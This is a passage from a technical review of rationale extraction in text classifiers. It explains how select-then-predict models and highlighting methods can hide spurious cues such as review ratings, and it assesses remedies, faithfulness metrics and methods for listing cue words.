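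The theory behind d-separation also assumes that the label has no effect on the text. The toy example breaks this assumption because the smell rating influences the overall verdict. After a favourable smell passage, the chance of a positive label is 90%. A favourable verdict raises this to 98.8%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 50%. The dropped verdict would add information, so the criterion would favour keeping it. Liu and colleagues consider the assumption natural because the text usually comes before the label. The text does come first when annotators label finished reviews, but not necessarily when beer reviewers give the ratings themselves.

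The choice of network can affect the rationale more than the cue does. On beer reviews with the correlations removed, the plain model's score for appearance fell from 72.3 with a small recurrent network to 14.7 with BERT. The d-separation method scored 80.1 with the recurrent network and 87.1 with BERT. Liu and colleagues say that results with pretrained models like BERT are very sensitive to training settings, for reasons that remain unclear. A bad rationale from a BERT-based selector is therefore weak evidence that the dataset contains a cue.

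### Learning from human marks

A selector can also learn from rationales that people have marked. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, use a small number of these to find shortcuts. They train a plain select-then-predict model without human marks, then run it on reviews that have them. If the model selects three or more consecutive tokens that nobody marked, they treat the sequence as a potential shortcut. In one film review, this procedure picked out a remark that the film had "received a lukewarm response on review sites".

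Yue and colleagues then use these sequences in two alternative ways. In the first, the predictor learns to give every label the same probability when given only the shortcut. In the second, an extra network learns to imitate the internal numbers that shortcuts produce, so that training can also discourage the use of shortcuts in reviews without human marks. They also create more training reviews by replacing the shortcut tokens with random tokens or tokens of similar meaning.

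Their experiments on film reviews put several remedies side by side, all with BERT:

| Method | Information needed beyond labels | Mechanism | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain select-then-predict | none | keeps the text that best predicts the label | 28.1 |
| InvRat | environments | penalises text whose link to the label varies | 28.6 |
| D-separation | none | matches predictions from the rationale and the full text | 29.1 |
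| Partly supervised | human marks on 25% of reviews | copies human marks where they exist | 30.4 |
| Shortcut discovery | human marks on 25% of reviews | also makes wrongly selected text uninformative | 33.2–37.4 |
| Fully supervised | human marks on all reviews | copies human marks | up to 40.2 |

The two methods that helped so much on beer reviews add at most one point on film reviews. Film reviews have no separate aspect ratings from which to build environments, and the main difficulty may not be a correlated passage. The shortcut step adds 3 to 7 points over using the same human marks without it. It also helps when all reviews have marks, raising the best fully supervised score from 40.2 to 43.2.

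However, "selected but not marked" is a broad definition of a shortcut, since it includes genuine evidence that the annotators overlooked or thought unnecessary to mark. Even the remark about the lukewarm response is a debatable example. Yue and colleagues argue that other people's opinions do not determine whether someone likes a film, but a critic who reports a poor reception is often agreeing with it.

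Human marks can also guide a classifier that doesn't extract a rationale. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and its relative DeBERTa with an added penalty that grows as the models' attention weights diverge from the human marks. These weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with randomly chosen tokens in place of the marked ones.

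On ordinary test data, the random tokens often helped just as much. Herrewijnen and colleagues think the penalty mainly adds noise, which keeps the classifier from memorising a small training set. To test this, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels, where memorising is the only way to improve. The models without a penalty soon began to overfit, but those with either kind of penalty did not.

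The human marks did have an advantage against a planted cue. In a quarter to three-quarters of 500 IMDB reviews, the researchers changed the punctuation to exclamation marks if the review was positive and to question marks if it was negative. They then tested the classifiers on reviews with this pattern reversed and on unaltered reviews. The scores below are macro F1 out of 100, for the loss function that worked best with each network:

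| Classifier and test | No penalty | Random tokens | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cue in 25% of training reviews, reversed | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| BERT, cue in 75%, unaltered reviews | 55 | 57 | 83 |
| DeBERTa, cue in 25%, reversed | 51 | 52 | 73 |
| DeBERTa, cue in 75%, reversed | 5 | 20 | 37 |

Classifiers trained with human marks did much better when the punctuation carried no information, but most still followed it when it contradicted the text. With the cue in 75% of the training reviews, BERT scored about 1 on the reversed test even with human marks. SHAP estimates each token's contribution by hiding different combinations of tokens. Its highlights came no closer to the human marks after this training, although the classifiers' behaviour had clearly changed. A developer who used SHAP to check the remedy could therefore have missed the improvement.

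Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether select-then-predict models can ignore misleading text inserted into the input at test time, as they should if the selector drops it. This worked in some cases, but the results depended heavily on the inserted text's wording and position. Training on human rationales did not guarantee an improvement. Training the selector on examples that contained inserted text helped more, improving performance under attack by up to 4.9%. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) likewise reports that human rationales failed to protect models against inserted text, which could shift the rationale to a spurious cue even when the predicted label stayed the same.

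### What rationale F1 measures

Most of these comparisons measure overlap with human marks, and the maximum score depends on how much text the model may select. In the beer experiment of Chang and colleagues, the precision and recall for appearance imply that people marked about 24 words per review. A model limited to 10 words could score no more than about 59, even if every word it chose was marked. InvRat's 29.4 is therefore better than it looks, at about half the maximum.

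People also differ in which words they mark. In *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), 332 people labeled the same ten IMDB reviews as positive or negative, and most of them also marked the words that supported their label. They almost always agreed on the label, but agreement on the marked words was only about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even among people given the same instructions and interface.

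The instructions explained little of this variation, even though some asked for "the most important" words and others for "ALL" relevant words. How often people chose each word correlated at 0.91 to 0.95 across six sets of instructions. The interface mattered more. A typical participant marked about 12% of the text when they could drag the mouse across several words, but about 5% when they had to click each word.

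Three groups of 18 participants annotated a review containing the phrase "worst movie I have seen", and all of them marked "worst". Nine participants marked the whole phrase in the group that could drag, three in the group that had to click, and one in the group asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". A model that selects just "worst" gets an F1 of 100 if the annotator marked one word and 33 if the annotator marked all five, even though the evidence is the same.

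Sullivan and colleagues question whether such marks should be treated as the correct answer when judging machine rationales. Averaging over many annotators would help, but marking rationales took participants about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. Disagreement between annotators is unlikely to fully explain differences as large as 12.3 against 53.5 on the beer reviews. It could matter more for the differences of a few points between methods on the film reviews.

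A planted cue avoids the problem because the test doesn't depend on what people would mark as good evidence. InvRat was 87.1% accurate when the punctuation was misleading, which shows directly that the cue no longer controlled its predictions.

People also mark words that look very much like spurious cues. Some participants in the study had to mark evidence for the opposite label too. In the negative review containing "worst movie", 7 of 18 people in each of two groups marked "Madsen fans", a reference to an actor, as evidence that the review might be positive. Only two people marked it when the instructions asked for words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews. The wording of the instructions may therefore matter, at least for an actor's name, and a selector that learns from human marks could learn to select the name too.

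## How can a rationale hide the cue?

A rationale shows only some of the words in a review. A cue among the omitted words can still determine the classifier's label, even when the words shown look like a good reason for that label and pass the usual tests.

### Two sufficient reasons in one review

In the hypothetical film reviews, the rating is right 98% of the time and the sentiment words 85%. The additive classifier gives a review containing "wonderful" and "7/10" a 99.6% probability of being positive. Deleting everything except "wonderful" lowers the probability to 85%, but the label is still positive, so "wonderful" passes as a sufficient reason. But changing the rating to "2/10" and keeping "wonderful" lowers the probability to about 10%. The rating therefore decides the label, but a reader who sees only "wonderful" can't tell that it does.

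DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, turned the two usual tests of faithfulness into scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label after reading the whole text x, and let r be the rationale:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is the good result, because it means that the rationale alone leaves the classifier about as confident as the full text. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the classifier loses confidence without the rationale. For the example review, the scores are:

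| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 85.0% | 98.0% | 0.146 | 0.016 |
| "7/10" | 98.0% | 85.0% | 0.016 | 0.146 |
| both | 99.6% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.496 |

"Wonderful" has a comprehensiveness of only 0.016, which is a reason to doubt it as a rationale, since the classifier hardly needs it. But "7/10" scores only 0.146, even though replacing it with "2/10" lowers the probability of a positive label by 89 percentage points. Deleting the rating understates its influence because "wonderful" still supports the same label and because probabilities flatten out near 100%. Log-odds don't flatten, and they fall by 3.89 when the rating is deleted, by 1.73 when "wonderful" is deleted, and by 7.78 when the rating is replaced with "2/10".

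Real film reviews are also redundant. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, computed both scores for a BERT classifier on the film reviews in ERASER, which average 774 tokens. The rationale was always the tenth of the tokens that a method ranked highest. (The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency; the table uses ERASER's.)

| Ranking method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
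|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Attention weights | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The classifier was almost as confident with only the tenth of each review that LIME highlighted as with the whole review, which gave LIME a good sufficiency score. But removing that tenth lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.38 on average, so the other nine-tenths often supported the same label. That support could have come from a rating or a director's name, and the sufficiency score would have been just as good.

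Good sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores don't rule out a hidden cue either. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper around the classifier that detects whether its input is a full review, a highlighted extract or a review with the highlights removed. It returns the classifier's own prediction for full reviews, full confidence in the label for extracts, and no confidence in it for reviews with the highlights removed. The predictions and highlights for full reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness of LIME's rationales rose from 0.38 to 0.82, and that of random rationales from 0.01 to 0.65. Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, but it works because both scores depend on how the classifier handles fragments that it doesn't receive in normal use, and an ordinary classifier may also handle those strangely.

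### Cues spread over the whole text

A product category or writing style can affect the label through many words that each contribute very little. Suppose a review has 100 tokens. One is "wonderful", with a weight of 1.73, and 60 are words typical of a formal style, each with a weight of 0.05 because formal reviews in the training data tended to be positive. The weights of the style words add up to 3.00, more than the weight of "wonderful", and the probability of a positive label is 99.1%.

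A highlighting method that scores every token correctly will give "wonderful" by far the highest score. If it highlights ten tokens, the other nine will be an arbitrary set of formal words, such as "therefore" and "regarding", which a reader will probably dismiss as noise. The classifier gives these ten tokens alone a 90% probability of being positive, so the rationale looks sufficient. Deleting any one formal word from the full review lowers the review's probability by 0.04 percentage points. But if someone rewrote the review in casual words that counted equally strongly toward negative, the probability would fall to 22% with "wonderful" still in place.

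The individual scores contain the necessary information, since the 60 small ones add up to 3.00. But the reader would have to know which words to add up, and a short highlight leaves out most of them.

Limiting the length of the rationale in a select-then-predict model also hides the cue. From ten formal words, the predictor would assign only a 62% probability to the positive label, compared with 85% from "wonderful" alone, so training favours selecting "wonderful". The rationale would then not show that formal reviews in the data are mostly positive.

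Keeping a random tenth of the tokens lowered the classifier's confidence by just 0.06 (the random row in the table above), less than keeping the tenth with the highest attention weights did. One would expect this if the evidence in film reviews were spread out, but it isn't proof, because BERT may be overconfident about any fragment. DeYoung and colleagues got a much worse sufficiency of 0.33 for random tokens from the same film reviews, but they used a different classifier and averaged over several rationale lengths, starting at 1% of the text. These experiments also did not distinguish diffuse cues from ordinary praise scattered through a long review.

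### Codes between selector and predictor

In a select-then-predict model, the selector reads the whole review, so it can infer the label and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words, regardless of what they mean. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this degeneration. In the paper's toy example, the selector keeps only the first word of a negative text and only the last word of a positive one, so the predictor can infer the label from the word's position. The rationale is short and predicts the label perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the text is positive or negative.

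They also looked for a code in the model of Lei and colleagues, trained on the parts of beer reviews that describe appearance. The model tended to select colour words. For a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected "dark-brown/black color". Most appearance passages mention a colour, so a selector could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. Accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text. These results hint at a code, but a colour word such as "yellow" might itself predict a poor rating in the data. Counting the labels of all reviews that mention yellow would distinguish a code from an ordinary spurious cue.

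Yu and colleagues proposed adding a second predictor that reads only the dropped words. The selector is then trained so that the selected words predict the label well and the dropped words predict it badly. A selector that sends only a code leaves the real evidence in the dropped words, where the second predictor can use it.

They tested this on two kinds of selector. One was the ordinary kind. The other first ran a full-text classifier and then chose words with that classifier's label as an extra input, which makes a code very easy to learn. Each model selected about eight words of an appearance passage. The table shows how accurately a predictor could label the passage from the selected words and from the dropped ones:

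| Model | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from dropped words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary selector, second predictor added | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that receives a label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Selector that receives a label, second predictor added | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A predictor given the full passage was right 87.1% of the time. The selector that received a label matched this with eight words, yet the words it dropped were more informative than those dropped by random selection. Much of the eight words' accuracy must therefore have come from a code. Adding the second predictor largely fixed this, but the dropped words still predicted the label 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for an empty text, so the rationale still left out a good deal of evidence.

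### Plausible codes

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), Zheng, Booth and colleagues argue that this remedy can fail. A selector could pass on all the real evidence, plus the first word of the text for one label or the first two words for the other. The dropped words would then be uninformative, as required, but the predictor could ignore the evidence and use only the number of opening words to predict the label.

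The problem in their next example is harder to notice. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and chooses a label. If the label is positive, the selector keeps the three most positive words in the text, and if it is negative, the three most negative. The predictor then reproduces the label from those words. The rationales all look sensible, but they don't show why the classifier chose the label.

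This construction can hide a rating completely. Suppose the classifier relies on the score at the end of this invented review: "Wonderful cast, dreadful script. 7/10." It labels the review "positive", the selector keeps "wonderful", and the predictor outputs "positive". If we change the score to "2/10", the selector keeps "dreadful" and the predictor outputs "negative". The rating controls both outputs without appearing in either rationale. Zheng and colleagues point out that one could train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, and that it would look like any other selector. They suggest that normal training could also produce such a network, but they did not show that it does.

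Their experiments tested whether people can understand the selector's choices. They trained two select-then-predict models on sentences from film reviews with five sentiment levels, then replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged. When a replacement left the model's prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed in 23% of cases for the model of Lei and colleagues and in 34% for a newer, more accurate one. In the newer model, more than 70% of the changed selections involved a word other than the one replaced.

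Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten of a model's decisions and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is close to chance.

These results show that the selectors are hard to predict, but not that they use a code. If a sentence contains "superb" and "wonderful", either word is an adequate rationale, and a small change elsewhere could switch a selector from one to the other even if it uses no code.

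### A shared encoder

Another remedy is to train the predictor more slowly than the selector, which is aimed at the feedback loop in which the predictor adapts to whatever the selector happens to send early in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *FR* that this usually led the standard model to choose better rationales, with the best results when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

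The FR method has a selector, which decides which words to keep, and a predictor, which predicts the label from those words. Both use the same encoder, the network that turns words into numbers, and differ only in a small final layer. Because the encoder also processes full reviews for the selector, it is less likely to adapt to meaningless fragments.

To test this, the researchers first trained the selector to signal the label by keeping or dropping the first word of a beer review, and stopped when this signal reached a chosen accuracy. They then trained the complete model to predict the palate rating.

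| Accuracy of the code at the start | Standard model: label accuracy / rationale F1 | FR: label accuracy / rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|
| about 63% | 87.2 / 43.9 | 84.0 / 59.6 |
| about 66% | 83.9 / 42.7 | 81.5 / 63.4 |
| about 71% | 84.1 / 10.8 | 88.3 / 58.1 |
| about 76% | 87.6 / 8.8 | 84.8 / 51.0 |

Without the artificial start, the rationale scores were 65.5 for the standard model and 67.0 for FR. As the initial code got stronger, the standard model's rationales became almost useless, but its label accuracy stayed between 84% and 88%, so someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the problem. FR's rationale score fell much less, though it still lost 16 points in the hardest case.

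The paper also proves that FR's predictor gives the same answer for all rationales that consist only of uninformative tokens. The proof assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that the model has fitted the data perfectly. It defines an uninformative token as one that adds no information about the label, whatever other words are present. The proof therefore doesn't cover a rating in a film review, which does add information, or the plausible code of Zheng and colleagues, which uses real sentiment words.

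### A correlation that selection creates

The model that gave a full stop as its rationale for a beer's appearance rating is another case of degeneration. Full stops are about equally common in positive and negative beer reviews, yet the predictor learned from them. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with FR's, attributes this to the selector's choices.

A dataset might contain 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, all with full stops. Early in training, the selector happens to send the predictor a full stop from 150 positive reviews and 100 negative ones. Since 60% of these full stops come from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as weak evidence for a positive label. The selector can then lower the prediction error by sending full stops from positive reviews and something else from negative ones. If it eventually sends full stops from 400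 positive reviews and 50 negative ones, 89% of the full stops the predictor receives will come from positive reviews.

P(positive | the review contains a full stop) is still 50%, but P(positive | the selector sent a full stop) is 89%. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked this difference and used the second kind of probability to estimate the first.

A strange rationale can therefore mislead developers about the data. A developer who sees the full stop might search the training reviews for a punctuation cue that isn't there, while whatever the selector used to recognise positive reviews stays hidden.

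The researchers trained a selector on beer reviews. Its only aim was to keep about 10% of the text, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments to judge the beer's aroma reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor given the full text. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. The researchers conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to use meaningless patterns.

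However, the first predictor did poorly on validation reviews, which Liu and colleagues link to overfitting. If the selector had created a correlation between certain tokens and the label, that correlation should have held in the validation reviews, because the same selector chose their tokens. Memorisation seems the more likely explanation. A tenth of an average review is about 14 tokens, and such fragments are distinctive enough for a network to memorise many of their labels. The 58% may also underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, since the full-text predictor was not trained on such short, broken inputs. The experiment does establish that a predictor can fit nearly any fragments it receives. The feedback between selector and predictor starts this way, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate the rest of the process.

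### Attacking the predictor

Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a second selector with the opposite goal, to find such patterns in a trained model. It looks for words in a negative review that make the predictor predict "positive", and words in a positive review that make it predict "negative". If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can succeed by selecting a full stop from a negative review. The attack fails on a thoroughly negative review if the predictor responds only to real praise, because the review contains none.

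Training alternates between improving the attacker, with the other parts fixed, and training the selector and predictor as usual. In the second step, the predictor also learns to assign 50% probability to each label when it receives the attacker's selections.

Attacks on ordinary select-then-predict models usually succeeded. After the extra training, the success rate fell to around 50%, the rate expected by chance. A review that criticises a beer's appearance may praise its taste, and an attacker can send that praise to the predictor, so the high initial rate does not clearly prove that the models had learned meaningless patterns.

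Mixed reviews also raise the worry that the extra training will teach the predictor to ignore genuine evidence. The paper answers this with a calculation. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews from which the selector sends a certain positive phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews from which the attacker sends it. The predictor's probability of a positive label for that phrase then settles at

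1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

If genuine praise appears in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, the result is 90%. The result is never below 75% as long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for codes and cues. A full stop is available in every review, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1 and the result is 75%. Without the attacker, a perfect code would reach nearly 100%. The extra training therefore makes a full stop less useful than genuine praise, which favours a selector that switches to praise. A high rating that appears in 98% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones would give 99%. The attacker can rarely select a high rating from a negative review, so this method would leave such a natural cue almost untouched. Liu and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they used the beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues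 had removed the strongest correlations.

The extra training raised the standard model's rationale F1 for beer appearance from 48.8 to 57.8 when rationales contained about 10% of the text. This was the largest gain across nine beer-review settings (three aspects, each at three rationale lengths). The smallest gain was 0.9 points, and the average was 4.4. Adding the extra training to FR raised F1 by 3.0 points on average.

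The researchers ran each setting of the text experiments only once, with a single random seed. They argue that improvements across so many settings can't be due to luck. This is a fair argument that the new method helps, since it did better in every comparison on beer and hotel reviews. It is less convincing as support for the size of any particular gain, including the 9.0 points, because the results of training select-then-predict models can vary quite a lot between runs.

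### Explaining a different classifier

Suppose a company uses the rating-based classifier and wants to know whether it relies on ratings. The company trains a select-then-predict model on the same reviews, using one of the methods that discourage spurious cues. The new model selects "wonderful", "dull" and similar words, and the company concludes that its original classifier doesn't rely on ratings.

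The conclusion does not follow, because the company has explained a second model, which may have learned a different rule from the same reviews.

Agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the new model's rationales explain the existing classifier's labels. In the hypothetical dataset, the existing classifier always follows the rating. If the new model always follows the sentiment words, the two models give the same label in the 83.6% of reviews where the rating and the words agree. For each of those reviews, the new model's rationale gives a sensible reason for the label, but the existing classifier chose that label because of the rating. As the new model gets better at avoiding the cue, its rationales become more misleading as an account of the existing classifier.

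The company would do better to train the new model on the existing classifier's answers instead of the original labels, and to leave out the methods that discourage the use of cues. The rating predicts those answers in every review, while the sentiment words predict them in only 83.6% of reviews, so training would strongly favor selecting the rating. The rationale would still come from a separate model, which might signal the answer through a code or select one of several passages that are each enough to predict it.

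### What exclusion guarantees

Supporters of select-then-predict models can reply that these objections underrate the guarantee that unselected text doesn't contribute to the prediction, which Liu and colleagues call "certification of exclusion". Highlighting methods don't offer this guarantee, because the classifier also processes the unhighlighted words, and nobody can be sure how they affected the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues call select-then-predict models inherently faithful and therefore don't compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for them.

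The guarantee holds fully for the predictor. If the rationale is "wonderful", the predictor never received "7/10", and editing the rating cannot change the answer as long as the selection stays the same. Tests of highlighting methods do not provide this certainty.

The whole model has no such guarantee, because editing a dropped word can change the selection. In the invented review with the wonderful cast and the dreadful script, changing the rating changed the rationale and therefore the label. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues confirm that one word can affect whether a selector keeps another. DeYoung and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the selector and predictor are independent. But training them separately wouldn't be enough, since the first code Zheng and colleagues describe works even with a predictor trained after the selector is finished.

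A selector that judges each sentence without seeing the others would come closer to guaranteeing that the rationale doesn't hide a cue, because a rating in the last sentence could not affect whether the model keeps "wonderful" in the first. DeYoung and colleagues tested a simple model that selects sentences by processing them one at a time. On film reviews, its macro F1 for the label was 75.0, compared with 91.4 for their version of Lei and colleagues' model. The two models also differed in other ways, so the restriction may account for only part of that gap.

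With an ordinary selector, a developer can test whether the dropped words affected the label of an individual review by editing those words and running the complete model again. If the label changes, the dropped words mattered. If the developer already knows about a cue, it is simpler to delete it before any part of the model reads the review, as Pang and Lee did with ratings.

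## Can many rationales be combined into a list of cues?

A rationale concerns one review, while a cue is a pattern across a dataset. If a highlighting method marks "Spielberg" in one review, the classifier may be using the name as a shortcut, or the highlight may be a mistake. If the method marks the name in most reviews that mention it, the highlight is unlikely to be a one-off mistake. Researchers have therefore developed methods that pool evidence from thousands of texts into a list of suspect words or phrases. Pooling evens out random errors but not systematic ones, such as a method's tendency to highlight the first token.

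### Counting words

The simplest list needs neither rationales nor a classifier. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, compare how often a word goes with a label with how often it would do so if it carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

n is the number of reviews that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them that are positive, and p₀ is the expected share, which is 0.5 in a balanced dataset. If a phrase occurs in 100 reviews and 70 of them are positive, z = 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, so the share of positive reviews is four standard errors above an even split.

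An older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of p̂ divided by the overall share of positive reviews. It ignores n, so the two measures can rank words in opposite orders, as these invented counts show:

| Reviews containing the word | Share positive | z | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 83% | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 70% | 4.0 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 6.0 | 0.08 |

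PMI ranks a word that occurred only once at the top. Earlier researchers avoided this with arbitrary cut-offs for rare words, which Gardner and colleagues replace with a significance test. Testing thousands of words produces some high scores by luck, so the threshold has to rise with the size of the vocabulary. For 28,000 words and a 1% error rate, the threshold is about z = 5. The phrase in the example would need 75 positive reviews out of 100 to reach it. A director's name that appears in 24 reviews could not reach it even if all 24 were positive, although an additive classifier may give the name a large weight.

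Collecting more data makes a correlation easier to detect but does not remove it. In the model that Gardner and colleagues use, whoever assembles the dataset has probability r of discarding each negative text that contains the word, which makes the share of positive texts 1 / (2 − r). With r = 0.57, that share is 70%. Going from 100 reviews to 400 leaves the share at 70% but doubles z from 4 to 8.

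The test cannot separate "excellent" from "Spielberg" because it uses only n and p̂. If each word occurs in 100 reviews and 70 of them are positive, z is 4 for both. Gardner and colleagues accept this, since they consider every single-word correlation spurious in a test of language understanding. They concede that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the goal is just to classify film reviews accurately. Eisenstein treats correlation with the label as necessary but not sufficient for a cue to be spurious, so a high z only makes a word a candidate.

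Word counts also miss cues that depend on a combination of words. In the planted-cue experiments where the order of "#0" and "#1" determined the label, both tokens occurred under both labels, so neither would stand out. Counts also describe only the data, so they can't show which words the classifier uses. When *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* applied the z-test to IMDB reviews, ratings appeared among the ten highest-ranked words but not the top five. The classifier did respond to ratings, but the counts would have given a developer no reason to pick them out from the other words in the top ten.

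### Comparing two datasets

Wang and colleagues produced their list of SST-2 words, such as "recycled" and "sitcom", with a three-step method that starts from the classifier and needs no human labels for words.

The first step ranks words by their importance to a BERT classifier. In its last layer, BERT combines the tokens into a summary of the text, from which it predicts the label. The method takes the attention weight that each token has in this summary and multiplies it by the probability of the predicted label, with a minus sign if that label is negative. It then averages the results over all occurrences of the word. Because a rare word can get a high average by accident, the final score includes a penalty:

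score = log(average importance) − λ / log(1 + number of occurrences)

With λ = 8 and natural logarithms, a word that occurs three times loses 5.8 points and one that occurs 1,000 times loses 1.2. The top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlap by only 56%, so Wang and colleagues understate the effect of λ when they describe the results as not very sensitive to it.

This ranking mixes cues with real sentiment words. The second step therefore runs the same classifier on texts from another domain, rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts one from the other. Invented scores for a film classifier show the idea and its weaknesses:

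| Word | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "Spielberg" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "ambitious" | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| "10/10" | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

"Spielberg" rises to the top of the list and "excellent" drops out, as intended. But "ambitious" also stays, even though it expresses a real opinion, because people use it more often about films than about restaurants.

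The third step is meant to remove such words. It replaces each remaining word with up to a fixed number of near-synonyms, taken from word vectors and two knowledge bases, and measures how much the classifier's accuracy changes. For "Spielberg", the replacements would be other directors, such as Cameron. If accuracy hardly changes, the method treats the word as genuine and drops it from the list. The reasoning is that a classifier that has learned the meaning of "ambitious" should treat a synonym the same way, while a shortcut based on one name should not work for another.

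That reasoning fails for a cue that covers a whole group of words. DistilBERT, for example, represented "maroon" and "teal" similarly after training on shoe reviews. If a classifier has learned that any mention of colour means a positive review, swapping one colour for another doesn't change the prediction, and the third step would rule out both words as cues.

To check the lists, Wang and colleagues showed each word with sample sentences to three paid annotators and asked, "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". A "no" confirmed the word as a cue. These are the shares of the top 50 words that people confirmed:

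| Dataset | After importance ranking | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

On SST-2, the annotators still considered two-thirds of the words on the final list genuine. The confirmed words included "bartenders", "patio" and "donuts" for Yelp, and "utensils" and brand names such as Pyrex for kitchen products.

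The 100% for kitchen products is evidence of spurious cues only if the classifier uses the listed words. The annotators judged the words, not the classifier, and most English words do not determine sentiment, so a random list of kitchen nouns would also score well. The confirmed words had high average importance scores, between 0.85 and 0.95, but these come from attention weights, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may not reflect how a model works. Using integrated gradients instead gave similar shares, 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp.

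Masking the confirmed words during training is a more practical check, and it made little difference. The kitchen classifier correctly labelled 99.15% of the kitchen reviews that contained these words, and retraining it with the words masked did not change that figure. Its accuracy on film sentences rose from 71.5% to 72.8%. Masking lowered a film-trained classifier's accuracy on electronics reviews from 84.3% to 84.1%. The listed words were therefore either minor cues or cues that mostly pointed to the right label.

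Wang and colleagues tested their method on biographies of surgeons and other physicians, in which gendered words were known to be spurious cues because earlier researchers had removed most female surgeons and male physicians. The method's top 50 words included 9 of the 12 gendered words in the data. The paper did not test the method on reviews with planted cues, although equally strong correlations are easy to create there.

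### Cues that both datasets share

The comparison can miss cues that occur in both domains. In the invented example, "10/10" gets the same small difference as "excellent" and drops off the list before anyone swaps it. Reviewers of films, restaurants and blenders all write scores into their reviews, so this method could easily miss scores, the most consequential natural cue for IMDB classifiers. Adding a third or fourth review dataset would not help if its reviewers write scores too.

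The choice of second dataset determines what the list can contain. Comparing reviews of kitchen products with reviews of electronics brings out kitchen brands. A dataset of film reviews without ratings would be more useful for finding ratings, but a developer would first have to suspect that the classifier relies on them.

The comparison also does not test whether a word predicts the label in the second dataset, because the same classifier scores both datasets. "Spielberg" scores low on restaurant reviews mainly because it rarely occurs there, and the rarity penalty lowers its score further. The second step therefore finds words typical of one domain, which overlap with spurious cues but are not the same.

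### Learning from labelled words

Wang and Culotta had earlier addressed the difference between "excellent" and "Spielberg" more directly. They had people label a few hundred words as genuine or spurious, then trained a second classifier to label more words the same way.

Its evidence comes from the matched sentences described earlier. For a word w that occurs in N sentences, with labels coded as 1 and −1, the estimated effect is:

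τ = (1/N) Σ (label of the sentence − label of its closest match without w)

Suppose "refreshing" occurs in ten positive sentences and six of their matches are negative. Each of those six pairs contributes 2, so τ = 1.2. If "Spielberg" also occurs in ten positive sentences but only one match is negative, τ = 0.2. A plain count would treat the two words alike because each occurs in ten positive sentences.

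Because many sentences have no close match, the word classifier also uses the similarity of the matches, the word's weight in the original sentiment classifier, and differences between the numbers that represent the matched sentences. On film reviews, average match similarity had a larger weight than τ (1.3 against 0.8). A close match makes the comparison more trustworthy, but it is less clear why similarity alone should indicate that a word is genuine, and the larger weight may be partly a quirk of the data.

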